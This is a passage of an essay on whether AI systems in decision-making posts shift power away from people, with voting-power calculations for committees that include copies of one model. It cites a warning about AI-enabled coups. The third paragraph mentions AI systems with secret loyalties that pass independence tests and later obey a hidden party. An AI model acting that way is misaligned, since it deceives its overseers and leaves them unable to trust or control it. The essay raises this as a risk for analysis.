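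*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) supports the view that the founder is in charge, though it considers a slightly different case. It argues that if the rules built into an AI coerce its users, the person or organisation that defined the rules is mainly responsible, and the AI is only the means. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI systems, which would make the ruler's power unusually stable. A government with machines in nearly every post could therefore be an extreme form of human rule.

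*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a rule for combining people's preferences rather than as one of the voters. If a program only collects five people's votes and announces what the majority wants, any of the 10 possible three-person coalitions can still decide the outcome, even though the program produces every decision.

One could test an AI member's independence by changing its owner's wishes and seeing whether its vote changes too. This works for questions on which the owner has a view, but an AI system that makes 10,000 decisions a day will mostly face questions its owner has never considered. Forethought also warns of AI systems with secret loyalties, which could pass every such test and then obey somebody else when it mattered.

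It is also unclear how many members several copies of one model should count as. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. The effect on a committee can be large. A standard measure of voting power, described in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power* (2021), is the probability that one member's vote changes the outcome when everyone votes independently and at random. For each member of a five-person committee, the probability is 37.5%.

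If two of the members are copies of one AI model and always vote alike, the pair changes the outcome 75% of the time, and each of the three people changes it 25% of the time. There is one all-human minimal coalition whether the two machines always agree or never do. An auditor can measure how often the machines vote alike, but that does not settle whether to count them as one member or two. Two people who get all their opinions from the same newspaper may vote alike just as often, and most people would still count them as two.

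People may agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether control has passed to machines. If a country could go back to running its grid by hand, but only with daily power cuts for three years, one person might call that a realistic way back and another might not.
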